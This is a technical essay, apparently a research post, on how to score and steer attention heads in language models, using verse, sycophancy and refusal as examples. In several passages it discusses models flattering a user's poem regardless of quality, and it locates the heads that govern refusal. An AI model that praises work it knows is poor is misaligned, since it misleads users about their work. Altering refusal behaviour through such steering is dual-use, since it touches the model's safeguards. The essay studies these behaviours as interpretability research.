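The swapped word changes several things. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* that the words that stay the same also influence the contrast. Their example is the pair "I love talking about weddings" and "I hate talking about weddings". Weddings mostly appear with love and celebration in a model's training data, so the shared words already lean positive. They conclude that a steering vector from this pair is biased. As evidence, they report that a probe classified neutral prompts, which had no steering word, as positive or negative in proportions that varied from model to model.

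Whether this biases the vector depends on how the words combine. Write a head's activation on the target prompt as $s_T + c + i_T$ and on the baseline prompt as $s_B + c + i_B$. Here $s$ comes from the swapped word, $c$ from the shared words, and $i$ from the interaction between the two. The difference is

$$(s_T - s_B) + (i_T - i_B)$$

The shared part $c$ cancels, however strongly it leans towards one side. The only part of the context that remains is the interaction, for instance if "hate" has an unusually large effect next to "weddings" because it is so unexpected there. The probe results of Chu and colleagues show that $c$ leans, but not that the interaction is large. In medical statistics, the topic would be called an effect modifier, which changes the size of an effect, rather than a confounder, which creates a false one.

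The interaction could still matter for the haiku. When the user hates a poem, a model might criticise it more severely if it is clumsy than if it is good, so a head's score may depend on which poems the researchers chose. Averaging over the 50 haiku gives the typical effect for poems like those, but if most of them are good, the average is weak evidence about bad ones.

### A two-by-two design for sycophancy

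Both problems are reasons to vary the quality of the poem as well as the user's opinion. This gives four prompts, in which the user likes or dislikes a good poem or a bad one. A sycophantic model praises whatever the user likes, and an accurate one praises the good poem, so their responses differ when the user dislikes the good poem or likes the bad one.

Suppose we patch one head at a time and measure how much this raises the probability of a critical response relative to a favourable one. The table shows the scores we would expect in an idealised case, where each head carries one piece of information and every effect has size 1. "Likes → dislikes" means we run the prompt in which the user likes the poem, but replace the head's output with its output from the prompt in which the user dislikes it.

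| What the head carries | Likes → dislikes, good poem | Likes → dislikes, bad poem | Good → bad poem, user likes it | Good → bad poem, user dislikes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's sentiment | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| The poem's quality | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Whether the user's opinion is accurate | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| A constant tendency to agree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row assumes that the model contradicts the user when this head signals that the user is wrong. If the poem is good, copying from the "dislikes" prompt makes the head signal that a user who likes the poem is wrong, so the model criticises it. If the poem is bad, the same copying makes the head signal that the user is right, so the model praises the poem and the score becomes negative.

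If all the poems are good, we see only the first column, in which a head for the user's sentiment and a head for the accuracy of the user's opinion look the same. With both kinds of poem, we can separate them by taking the average of the first two scores and half their difference:

$$\text{sentiment} = \frac{S_{\text{good}} + S_{\text{bad}}}{2} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{S_{\text{good}} - S_{\text{bad}}}{2}$$

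The sentiment head gets 1 for sentiment and 0 for accuracy, and the accuracy head gets the reverse. Real heads will probably be mixed. A head that scores 1.4 on good poems and 0.6 on bad ones gets 1.0 for sentiment and 0.4 for accuracy. But the 0.4 might only mean that the model was already likely to criticise the bad poems, so the patch had less room to have an effect.

The last row is the biggest problem for a study of sycophancy. If a head makes the model agree with the user whatever the user thinks, its output is the same on all four prompts, so copying it changes nothing. To find such a head, we need a contrast that changes the model's tendency to agree, such as "Be polite" against "Be frank". The effect should then change direction with the user's opinion, because a franker model would criticise a bad poem that the user likes and praise a good poem that the user dislikes.

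The good and bad poems should differ by one word and have the same number of tokens, and readers should confirm that the change really makes the poem worse. The favourable and critical responses should mention nothing specific to either version. Quality also has to affect the model's response to some extent. If the model always follows the user, heads that carry quality or accuracy will score zero because the rest of the model doesn't use their output. Using factual claims instead of poems would avoid arguments about taste. "The Earth is round" and "the Earth is flat" also differ by one word, and a user can affirm or deny either.

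### Looking for the variables without naming them

In the two-by-two design, the experimenter has to think of the competing variables in advance. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to discover them from the model's behaviour. The method needs no labels for the concepts, but it needs the prompts sorted by behaviour, for example into those the model nearly always, sometimes and rarely refuses.

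Goyal and colleagues use the running example of a model that predicts from a short biography whether a person earns a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for middle-income occupations its prediction depends on gender. This gives four classes of behaviour, determined by two variables, occupation and gender. The method compresses the model's final-layer activations into a few dimensions from which a simple predictor can recover the class. It also requires that, for each pair of classes, changing a single dimension can move some example from one class to the other. Goyal and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true variables, up to order and scale, if each variable is the one that separates some pair of classes and the classes depend on the variables in a suitably simple way.

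To test this, they used real biographies with simulated answers, so that they knew the true variables. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how cleanly the dimensions separate the variables. Without the one-dimension requirement, it scored 0.05.

They then applied it to real refusals by the same model, using harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and prompts that only look harmful. After looking at a plot of the prompts in two dimensions, they interpreted one dimension as harmfulness and the other as topic. This supports the suspicion that refusal depends on more than one variable, but they chose the number of dimensions themselves and had no ground truth to check their interpretation against.

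The method could not test GCM's graphs on GCM's current data. Each dimension has to separate some pair of classes, and two classes, such as refusal and help, form only one pair. The method would allow only one variable, whatever the model does, so we would first have to add a third class, such as requests that the model answers with a warning.

### When it matters which variable the heads carry

Someone who only wants to steer the model may reasonably reply that this doesn't matter. If steering certain heads makes the model write verse, the user has little reason to care whether those heads carry the instruction or the rhyme. The experimenter can check the output directly, and giving the variable the wrong name doesn't change that output.

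This reply holds as long as people use steering in situations where the variables still go together, as they did in the prompt pairs. They usually will for verse but often won't for sycophancy, because real users sometimes dislike good work and sometimes say things that are true. If the selected heads carry the user's sentiment, steering them will make the model harsher with everyone, including users who are already too hard on their own poems. Anyone who plans to rely on the steering should at least test it on those users first, even if they don't care how the model works.

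Successfully steering a model through certain heads does not prove that sycophancy *resides* in them. Heads that only register whether the user likes the poem could pass every test in the haiku dataset, and an honest model would also need such heads, at least to understand what the user said.

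## Scoring an attention head with two full responses

Whichever variable a head carries, its score measures how far its output moves the model from preferring one stored text towards preferring another. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, the current title of their preprint, measure this for one head at a time. With the prompts "Respond in prose. What is time?" and "Respond in verse. What is time?", the procedure is as follows:

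1. Run the model on the verse prompt and store the head's output at each token of the prompt.
2. Run the model on the prose prompt, but put the stored output in place of the head's own.
3. With the replacement in force, feed in the stored poem after the prose prompt and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens.
4. Do the same with the stored prose answer.
5. Subtract the prose answer's log-probability from the poem's.
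6. Average the result over all 50 pairs, and rank the heads by their averages.

For one pair, the score of head $h$ is

$$S(h) = \log \pi(r_{\text{target}} \mid p_{\text{base}}, z_h \leftarrow z_h(p_{\text{target}})) - \log \pi(r_{\text{base}} \mid p_{\text{base}}, z_h \leftarrow z_h(p_{\text{target}}))$$

where $z_h$ is the head's output and the arrow stands for the replacement. Both terms use the prose prompt and the same replacement, and only the text being scored differs.

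As the formula stands, the stored output comes from the prompt alone, so there is nothing to copy at the response positions, and the head computes its output there as usual. The patch can still affect the fortieth token of the poem, because heads in later layers can attend to the altered prompt. But a head that contributes mainly while the model is writing, for example by attending to the word "verse" before each line break, would receive a low score if the patch covered only the prompt.

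### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, but they show how the score behaves.

| Run on the prose prompt | Poem | Prose answer | Difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | −210 | −90 | −120 | |
| Head A patched | −170 | −100 | −70 | +50 |
| Head B patched | −208 | −91 | −117 | +3 |

Without a patch, the prose answer is $e^{120}$ (about 10⁵²) times as probable as the poem. Patching head A reduces this factor to about 10³⁰, so the model still has no realistic chance of writing the poem. The improvement is easier to see per token. If the poem has 128 tokens, patching head A raises their typical probability (the geometric mean) from 19% to 27%, while patching head B leaves it below 20%.

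Head A therefore ranks far above head B, even though the model would probably write prose in both cases.

### The missing unpatched term

In this example, the formula gives −70 for head A and −117 for head B, whereas the changes are 50 and 3. The February preprint describes the score as an increase, but its formula omits the unpatched run, so it gives the difference after patching rather than how much patching changed it. In Pearl's notation, the formula contains $Y(0, Z(1))$ but doesn't subtract $Y(0, Z(0))$. The earlier workshop abstract by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues described a change.

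The ranking comes out the same either way. Write $S_i(h)$ for the patched difference on pair $i$ and $U_i$ for the unpatched one. The average change is

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\bigl(S_i(h) - U_i\bigr) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} S_i(h) - \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} U_i$$

The last term doesn't depend on the head, so leaving it out shifts every head's average by the same amount and doesn't change their order.

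This argument holds only if we average every head over the same pairs. Suppose a second pair has an unpatched difference of −40, and we test head A only on the first pair and head B only on the second, where it changes nothing. Their levels are −70 and −40, so head B ranks first despite having no effect. Heads could end up with different pairs if some runs failed, or if someone tested each head on a few random pairs to save computation.

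It also requires a plain average. If we ranked heads by the absolute size of their levels, head B (117) would rank above head A (70). With medians, ranking by change and ranking by level can give different results. Suppose three pairs have unpatched differences of −120, −60 and −20. One head raises them by 5, 5 and 0, and another by 0, 8 and 0. The first has the larger median change (5 against 0), but the second has the higher median level (−52 against −55).

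Using levels also removes the zero point, which other researchers rely on. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* replaces all negative scores with zero. Doing this to levels would set the scores of both our heads to zero. A negative change means that the patch moved the model towards the baseline response, but it needs careful interpretation. When Liu and colleagues switched off heads with negative scores in their vision–language models, accuracy fell gradually instead of consistently improving. They concluded that a negative score reflects a clash between the copied output and the rest of the run, and need not mean that the head does harm in ordinary use.

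Scoring a head by the change in log-odds also allows comparisons between conditions. In the smallest of her three models, Wessel found that one head's score on the ABB pattern rose from 0.9 with one example in the prompt to 7.4 with ten. The patch therefore multiplied the odds by roughly 2.5 with one example and by roughly 1,600 with ten. The model also becomes more accurate with more examples, so reporting levels of log-odds instead of changes would have mixed the head's growing effect with the model's growing preference for the right answer.

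Including the unpatched term would add very little computation. The unpatched run is the same for every head, so the term takes only two readings per pair, or 100 in total. The patched runs take 100,000 readings for a thousand heads, which is why Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also estimate the scores from gradients.

### What the prose answer adds

Scoring heads by the poem alone would give high scores to some heads that would make almost any answer to the question more probable. Suppose patching head C raises the log-probability of both texts by 30, to −180 for the poem and −60 for the prose answer. By the poem alone, head C's rise of 30 looks nearly as good as head A's 40. The difference between the two texts is still −120, so the two-text score correctly gives head C a change of zero.

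But the subtraction also lets a head score well without making the poem more likely. Suppose patching head D leaves the poem at −210 and lowers the prose answer from −90 to −140. The difference is −70, the same as for head A. Patching head D may have shifted the model away from prose or toward a different prose answer. The score can't distinguish the two because it includes only one of the many possible prose answers.

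A head's score could rise merely because patching it makes the model less certain. The prose answer was decoded greedily, so it consists of tokens that had high probability on this prompt, while the poem contains many that had low probability. If a patch flattens the model's probabilities, a likely token may fall from 0.9 to 0.7, which lowers its log-probability by 0.25, while an unlikely one may rise from 0.01 to 0.03, which adds 1.1. The difference then moves towards the poem even though the patch did nothing specific to verse.

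Reporting the two terms separately would show that head A gets 40 of its 50 points from the poem and head D gets none from it. Scoring a third text that neither prompt asks for, such as a French answer to the same question, would help identify patches that only flatten the probabilities, because they should make the French answer more likely too.

### Whole responses against single words

Most earlier work on attention heads scored a single token. The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw number that a model computes for each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities, and the conversion divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total. For two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$ with logits $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$, the total cancels:

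$$\log \pi(a \mid p) - \log \pi(b \mid p) = \ell_a - \ell_b$$

The score for full responses therefore extends the logit difference to longer texts. The two measures are identical when each response is one token long. With longer responses, the softmax totals no longer cancel after the first token, because the model's input then differs between the two responses.

Li and Webb use the single-token measure on a memory task where one token contains the whole answer, so scoring more text would add nothing. The model reads two pairs of words followed by the first word of one pair, and has to give the second word of that pair. With "cup red door blue cup", for example, the answer is "red". If the pairs swap places, the answer is still "red", but it now belongs to the second pair. If a head carries the position of the pair, patching it from the first prompt into the second should make the model answer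 "blue". Li and Webb score each head by how far the patch moves the logit difference toward that answer, and find the effect concentrated in two heads of the first layer.

Averaging such scores over many prompts and keeping the top heads also predates GCM. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) did this for GPT-J, using prompts that give examples of a task and leave the model to infer the rule. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applied the idea to spatial relations in images. It averages a head's activation over all prompts for a relation, such as "above", then patches this average into prompts whose four examples each show a different relation. GCM instead patches in the head's output from the paired prompt, including any details of the particular question, and averages only the scores.

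It is hard to say which token we should score in a critique of a haiku. In the preprint's example, the flattering critique begins "The haiku you've shared is a beautiful" and the steered one begins "While the haiku you've shared does evoke". Comparing "While" with "The" would give a high score to any head that makes the model open with a concession, including heads that have nothing to do with criticism. The steered critique names the haiku's faults, such as a missing connection between the rain and the doctor, much later and in words that nobody could have listed beforehand.

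Sankaranarayanan and colleagues object to detecting refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". They argue that this confuses the style of a refusal with refusing and may overestimate how often models refuse. They also found responses that expressed hesitation and then answered the question. If heads were scored on the word "sorry", a head that only makes the model apologise would score highly even if the model then helped.

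There is some evidence that heads that matter for a one-word answer can matter less when the model writes at length. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) patched individual heads in Gemma-4-26B, a vision–language model, on problems that require finding the option with the same abstract relation as an example. A few heads carried nearly all of the effect. Switching off the three strongest reduced the model's accuracy to chance when it answered directly, but it scored 100% again when it could write out its reasoning first. The reasoning evidently gave the model another way to reach the answer, which patching the direct answer could not have revealed.

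None of this shows that scoring full responses finds better places to steer than scoring one well-chosen token. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the best steering locations are the same for single tokens and long responses. A direct comparison would be easy for refusal, because its stock phrases supply obvious candidates for the single token.

### The mediation fraction

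Studies of vision–language models in 2026 took a middle course, scoring answers of several tokens but only the tokens that matter. Schaumlöffel and colleagues start from an image with an object erased, patch in one head's output from the original image, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. They call this the mediation fraction. With $L$ for the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answer, the version that Liu and colleagues use is

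$$\text{MF} = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{source}}}$$

where the source is the original image and the base is the edited one. A value of 1 means that the patch restored everything, and 0 means that it restored nothing. This formula includes the unpatched run, so it measures a change.

If the poem has a log-probability of −85 on the verse prompt, we can calculate the fraction for head A. Patching raised the poem's log-probability from −210 to −170, which is 40 out of a possible 125, or 32%. Schaumlöffel and colleagues use perplexity, the exponential of $L$, in place of $L$. With 128 tokens, the perplexities for −210, −170 and −85 are 5.16, 3.77 and 1.94, so the same patch restores 43%. The two studies' fractions are therefore not directly comparable, even though the formulas look alike.

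Dividing by the total gap also changes how much each pair counts. Suppose switching fully from the prose prompt to the verse prompt adds 240 points on one pair and 60 on another. Head A gains 50 and 5, and another head gains 20 and 30. Head A has the higher average gain (27.5 against 25), but the other head has the higher average fraction (29% against 15%). With plain averages, the pairs whose responses differ most in probability affect the ranking most. Fractions avoid this but become unstable when the gap is small, since a stray change of 1 is 50% of a gap of 2. Researchers who use fractions therefore have a particular reason to discard pairs in which removing the object has little effect.

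The choice of which answer to score also affects the ranking a good deal. Schaumlöffel and colleagues scored heads for two tasks on the same images, locating an object and confirming that it is present. The top ten heads for the two tasks had two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Liu and colleagues compared locating objects with judging their relative positions and found two or three shared heads in the top ten. The prompts also differed between tasks, so the answers alone may not account for all of the difference in heads. Still, two reasonable ways of scoring "verse" may lead to different heads.

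### One poem in place of all poems

We want to know which heads make the model write verse, but the score only tells us which heads make one particular poem more likely. The distance between the two can be large. Let $P(V \mid p)$ be the probability that the model responds to prompt $p$ with any verse at all. The log-probability of a single poem $r$ splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(r \mid p) = \log P(V \mid p) + \log \pi(r \mid p, V)$$

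The first part is how likely the model is to write verse, and the second is how likely it is to write this poem if it writes verse. Only the first part measures the behaviour we want, and its increase is limited because no probability can exceed 1. Suppose the model responds to the prose prompt with verse once in a thousand times, so that $\log P(V \mid p)$ is −6.9. A patch can then raise the first part by at most 6.9. Head A raised the poem's log-probability by 40, so at least 33 of that increase must come from making this poem more likely given that the model writes verse.

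Some of the 33 points may still be relevant. For example, if the rare verse that follows a prose prompt is mostly quotation, a head might shift the model towards original short-lined poems like the one it writes when asked. But the points could also come from a head that makes the model more likely to compare time to a river.

The opposite error is also possible. Imagine a head that raises the probability of verse from 0.001 to 0.9 but leads the model to write about sand and clocks. The first effect adds 6.8 to the river poem's log-probability, and the second subtracts 10 by making the poem less likely relative to other verse, for a net fall of 3.2. This head would be the best in the model for steering, yet its contribution measured through the poem would be negative.

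Averaging over 50 questions reduces the influence of details specific to one poem, such as the river, but it cannot remove the influence of features that all the stored poems share. If the model's poems tend to mention shadows and rain, heads that promote those words will score well on every pair. Someone steering the model might not mind, but the heads they found would be for the kind of poem this model tends to write rather than for verse in general.

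Schaumlöffel and colleagues had a milder form of the same problem. They originally asked their models to list all the objects in an image. The models name objects in an arbitrary order, which spreads the probability over many equally good answers and made the scores too noisy for patching. For patching, they asked a yes-or-no question instead, which a single token can answer. A list of five objects has 120 possible orders, but there are vastly more ways to write a poem about time, and no yes-or-no question would capture whether the model writes one.

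A practical remedy would be to sample ten different poems from the model for each verse prompt and average the score over them. If the top heads stayed the same, a single poem would represent the others well enough. The top heads for refusal would probably stay the same under this test, since refusals resemble one another much more than poems do.

### Length and improbable tokens

The score is a sum over tokens, so longer responses contribute more terms. This does no harm if both responses have the same length, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues generate responses of about 128 tokens, but their printed examples vary more in length. The prose answer to "What is sorrow?" has 31 words and the steered poem only 12. If the stored responses differed as much, a patch that lowered the log-probability of every word by 0.1 would lower the prose answer's total by 3.1 points and the poem's by 1.2, so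 the head would gain 1.9 points for making both responses less likely. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens, as Liu and colleagues do, would prevent this.

A few improbable tokens can also outweigh all the others. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 6.9 points, as much as 69 tokens that each become about 10% more probable. Head A's 40 points on the poem might consist of about 0.3 points on each of the 128 tokens or 10 points on each of four. The score is the same, but in the second case the head may only have made a few odd words less surprising.

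Schaumlöffel and colleagues leave out tokens at the other extreme. When a model gives an object's location, it writes brackets and commas that it can predict almost perfectly, and these would have dominated the perplexity. Liu and colleagues likewise score only the digits of the coordinates. In GCM's sum, surprising tokens need watching but these predictable ones are harmless, because a token with a probability near 1 in both runs adds almost nothing to the change.

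Whether it is bad for a few tokens to dominate depends on which ones they are. If most of the gain falls on the line breaks, the head is probably involved in writing verse. If it falls on "River", the head may just like rivers. An experimenter could find out by printing the gain for each token, which requires no further runs:

$$d_t(h) = \log \pi(r_t \mid p_{\text{base}}, z_h \leftarrow z_h(p_{\text{target}}), r_{<t}) - \log \pi(r_t \mid p_{\text{base}}, r_{<t})$$

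Here $r_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. These gains add up to head A's 40 points over the poem. Capping each gain at, say, 2 points would show whether the ranking depends on a few extreme values.

### Whether later tokens still carry a signal

When the model reads the stored poem, it predicts each token from the prompt and the poem's earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. The prompt is therefore soon not the only evidence of whether the response should be in verse. At the first token, the model has only the instruction to write prose, so "River" is very unlikely. After "River without end, time flows silent", it would probably continue in verse with either prompt, so a patch that carries the request for verse has little further effect on the token probabilities.

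Refusals should show this even more strongly. The preprint's steered refusal starts "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model, I", and after those words almost any prompt would make "cannot" likely. There are also signs that refusal is determined before the model writes anything. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the first word of its response, track whether it accepts or refuses. If the outcome is fixed by then, a few opening tokens would supply most of a head's score, and the remaining hundred or so would mainly add noise. The responses that hesitate and then help are a reason for caution, because their openings did not determine whether the model helped.

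The flattering critique of the lilac haiku covers imagery, tone, structure, emotion and originality, and under each heading the model can either praise or find fault. Praising the imagery makes praise for the tone more likely but far from certain. I therefore expect later tokens to contribute more for sycophancy than for refusal. I expect verse to fall somewhere in between, because the model can return to prose at the end of a stanza.

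Work on steering supports the more general claim that some tokens matter more than others. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) limits how many tokens a steering method can intervene on and compares ways of choosing them. Across two models and three target behaviours, its two proposed selection methods shifted the model's behaviour more than other methods under the same limit. They also kept the text more fluent than steering at every token did. But these results concern where to intervene while the model is writing, and well-chosen tokens need not be early ones.

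The per-token gains would answer the question for GCM. One could also rank the heads three times, using the first token, the first ten and all 128, and compare the top 5% of each list. If ten tokens gave nearly the same heads as 128, the shorter score would take less compute and depend less on how one poem happens to be worded. If the lists differed, steering with each set of heads would show which tokens are worth including in the score.

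## Faster scores from gradients and from switching heads off

Scoring every head exactly takes a separate patched run for each head, pair and response. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen1.5-14B / config.json*, the model's published settings file, Qwen1.5-14B has 40 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,600 heads. With 50 pairs and two responses per pair, the number of patched runs is

$$40 \times 40 \times 50 \times 2 = 160{,}000$$

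Hugging Face's *OLMo-2-1124-13B / config.json* gives the same numbers of layers and heads.

At a tenth of a second per run, the whole job would take about four and a half hours, which is practical for one behaviour in one model. It becomes impractical with larger models or smaller components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B for a single 1,024-token prompt, and exact patching would need a run for each.

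Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effects of all these patches at once. According to Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass. A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model. A backward pass starts from the result and works back through the layers, calculating how sensitive the result is to each activation.

For GCM, this count seems slightly too low, because the poem and the prose answer are different texts and the model has to read each of them after the prose prompt. With the run on the verse prompt, each pair needs three forward passes and two backward passes. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so 50 pairs take as much compute as about 350 forward passes. Exact patching still takes more than 400 times as much.

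### The straight-line estimate

Write $R(z)$ for the poem's log-probability minus the prose answer's on the prose prompt when a given head outputs $z$. The head's own outputs on the two prompts are $z_{\text{base}}$ and $z_{\text{target}}$. Instead of computing $R(z_{\text{target}})$ with a patched run, attribution patching assumes that $R$ continues in a straight line from $z_{\text{base}}$, which is a first-order Taylor expansion:

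$$R(z_{\text{target}}) - R(z_{\text{base}}) \approx \nabla R(z_{\text{base}}) \cdot (z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{base}})$$

The gradient $\nabla R$ lists how fast $R$ rises as each number in the head's output increases. Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, (1, 0) on the prose prompt and (1.5, 2) on the verse prompt, and the gradient is (4, 3). The outputs differ by (0.5, 2), so the estimated change in $R$ is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 = 8. For a real head, we add up these products over all its numbers and all the patched positions. This method is faster because one backward pass per response gives the gradients for all 1,600 heads.

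Since this is a change and the preprint's exact score is a level, only the rankings are comparable.

The February preprint also prints the difference in the opposite order, as $z_{\text{base}} - z_{\text{target}}$. This reverses the sign of every score, so the head above would get −8 and a ranking from highest to lowest would put the best heads at the bottom. The correct order for GCM is the incoming value minus the component's current value, which is also the order used by Kramár and colleagues, *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

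Ranking heads by absolute value would hide the mistake, but it would also mix heads that push towards verse with heads that push towards prose. The reversed sign is probably a misprint, since the heads Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose with the estimate steered about as well as those they chose with exact patching.

### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate is exact if $R$ really is a straight line between the two outputs. To see how badly it can fail otherwise, suppose that a head outputs a single number and that

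$$R(z) = \frac{10}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This curve is almost flat below −5 and above 5, and rises steeply around 0. If the head outputs −6 on the prose prompt and 6 on the verse prompt, patching raises $R$ by about 9.95. The slope at −6 is only 0.025, so multiplying it by the distance of 12 gives an estimate of 0.30. A head with a constant slope and a true effect of 1 would rank above this one, even though patching it raises $R$ by only about a tenth as much.

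The estimate can also be too high. If the head starts at 0, where the slope is 2.5, and moves to 6, the estimate is 15 but the true change is about 5.

Attention produces curves of this shape. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can read, and it gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query better. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key varies, the weight on its position is a logistic function of the match. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a tiny change to the query barely changes the weights. But replacing the query with the one from the other prompt may move the attention to a different token.

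Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing so for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. This fix accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components in their Pythia-12B example, where the prompts name a city and the model outputs the country.

The repair would not help GCM much. GCM replaces a head's output after the head has computed its attention weights, so the repair has nothing to correct in that head. The new output changes the queries and keys of heads in later layers, whose attention may also be saturated, but the repair doesn't cover those later heads.

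The other failure they describe comes from effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises $R$ by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −9.9, the head's estimate jumps to 10. GradDrop then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a model with 40 layers, our head would get 0 when its own layer is blocked, 10 once and 0.1 the other 38 times:

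$$\frac{0 + 10 + 38 \times 0.1}{39} \approx 0.35$$

This is still too low, but we are now less likely to miss the head. GradDrop needs up to 40 more backward passes for each text we score. It also discards the direction of the effect, which is acceptable when we are looking for every component that matters but not when we are looking for heads that push towards verse.

Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, so averaging over many pairs, such as GCM's 50, reduces the benefit of GradDrop. To score attention components over many prompts, they recommend using only the repair for queries and keys.

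They also recommend using the estimates to decide which components to patch exactly. Doing this for the top 10% of Qwen's heads would take 160 × 50 × 2 = 16,000 patched runs, a tenth of the full number. It would expose heads whose effects were overestimated, but not heads left out of the top 10% because their effects were underestimated. To look for those, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed.

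Their experiments mostly measured the log-probability of one next token, and they advise caution in other settings, which include GCM's 128-token responses. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues themselves note that the estimate agrees less well with exact patching in the first and last layers.

### Better estimates since 2024

Integrated gradients improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points along a path between the two conditions, instead of using the gradient at a single point. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version that gradually turns the embeddings of one prompt into those of the other, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) adopts it as more accurate than the plain estimate. Using more points requires more passes through the model.

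Another is to account for how the slope itself is changing. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta = z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{base}}$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, the estimate becomes

$$\nabla R \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$$

The program can compute this without building the whole matrix, at about three times the cost of a backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and correct each one separately. Here is what these methods give for the logistic curve, if we apply them to the head's own output:

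| Method | Estimated change from −6 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the starting point | 0.30 |
| Gradient plus second-order term | 2.06 |
| Average of gradients at four points | 9.60 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | 9.91 |
| Exact patching | 9.95 |

Zhang and Wang also compute a reliability score by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the plain estimate. A score far below 1 means the plain estimate is probably accurate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Our head scores about 6, so its estimate would be flagged as unreliable.

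They tested the correction on five model families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. They also found that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting only for the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They therefore consider the repairs of Kramár and colleagues incomplete. GCM is a good example, since all the non-linearity that matters for a head's output comes later in the network.

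The correction seems to have little use for GCM, though. The formula treats one component at a time, and if we have to calculate it separately for each head, it takes more compute than the single forward pass that would give the exact answer. Someone with a short list of doubtful heads may as well patch them directly.

Jafari and colleagues still use two forward passes and one backward pass, but they change the backward pass to follow rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Among other things, they treat attention weights and the scaling factors in normalisation layers as constants, which makes the calculation closer to linear.

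They compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which two people's names trade places. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLPs (the parts of a layer that work on each position separately), the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains were largest for MLPs and for the vectors that pass between layers, so GCM, which scores attention heads, might gain less. Treating attention weights as constants also ignores a head's effect on which positions later heads attend to.

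The plain estimate may not work in a new model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one, π0.5, the correlation between the estimated and exact effects was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When directions in the instructions were changed, the estimated effect was positive and the largest of any change tested, but the effect measured by exact patching was negative.

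One can check the estimates with little compute by patching a random sample of heads exactly and comparing the scores. For 100 of Qwen's heads, this would take 10,000 runs. The sample should be random because checking only the top-ranked heads would miss good heads that the estimate ranked near the bottom.

### Switching heads off

GCM's third score replaces a head's output with zeros (a knockout), then compares the probabilities of the two responses on the prose prompt as before. This is hardly faster than exact patching, because it saves only the 50 runs that record activations on the verse prompts and still needs a separate run for every head, pair and response. We could also estimate knockouts from gradients by using $0 - z_{\text{base}}$ as the difference in the Taylor formula.

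The more important difference is that a knockout doesn't use the head's output on the verse prompt at all. Suppose only two heads affect the result, each with a single number as its output, and

$$R = z_1 + 3z_2$$

Head 1 outputs 5 on both prompts. Head 2 outputs 0 on the prose prompt and 2 on the verse prompt. On the prose prompt, $R$ is therefore 5, and the two interventions change it as follows:

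| | Output on prose prompt | Output on verse prompt | Change from patching | Change from knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 2 | +6 | 0 |

A knockout finds heads that the model is using on the prose prompt, while patching finds heads whose contribution differs between the prompts. Head 2 is the one we want for steering because activating it moves the model towards verse. The knockout can't find head 2 because it is already off on the prose prompt, so it gets the same score as a head that does nothing on any prompt.

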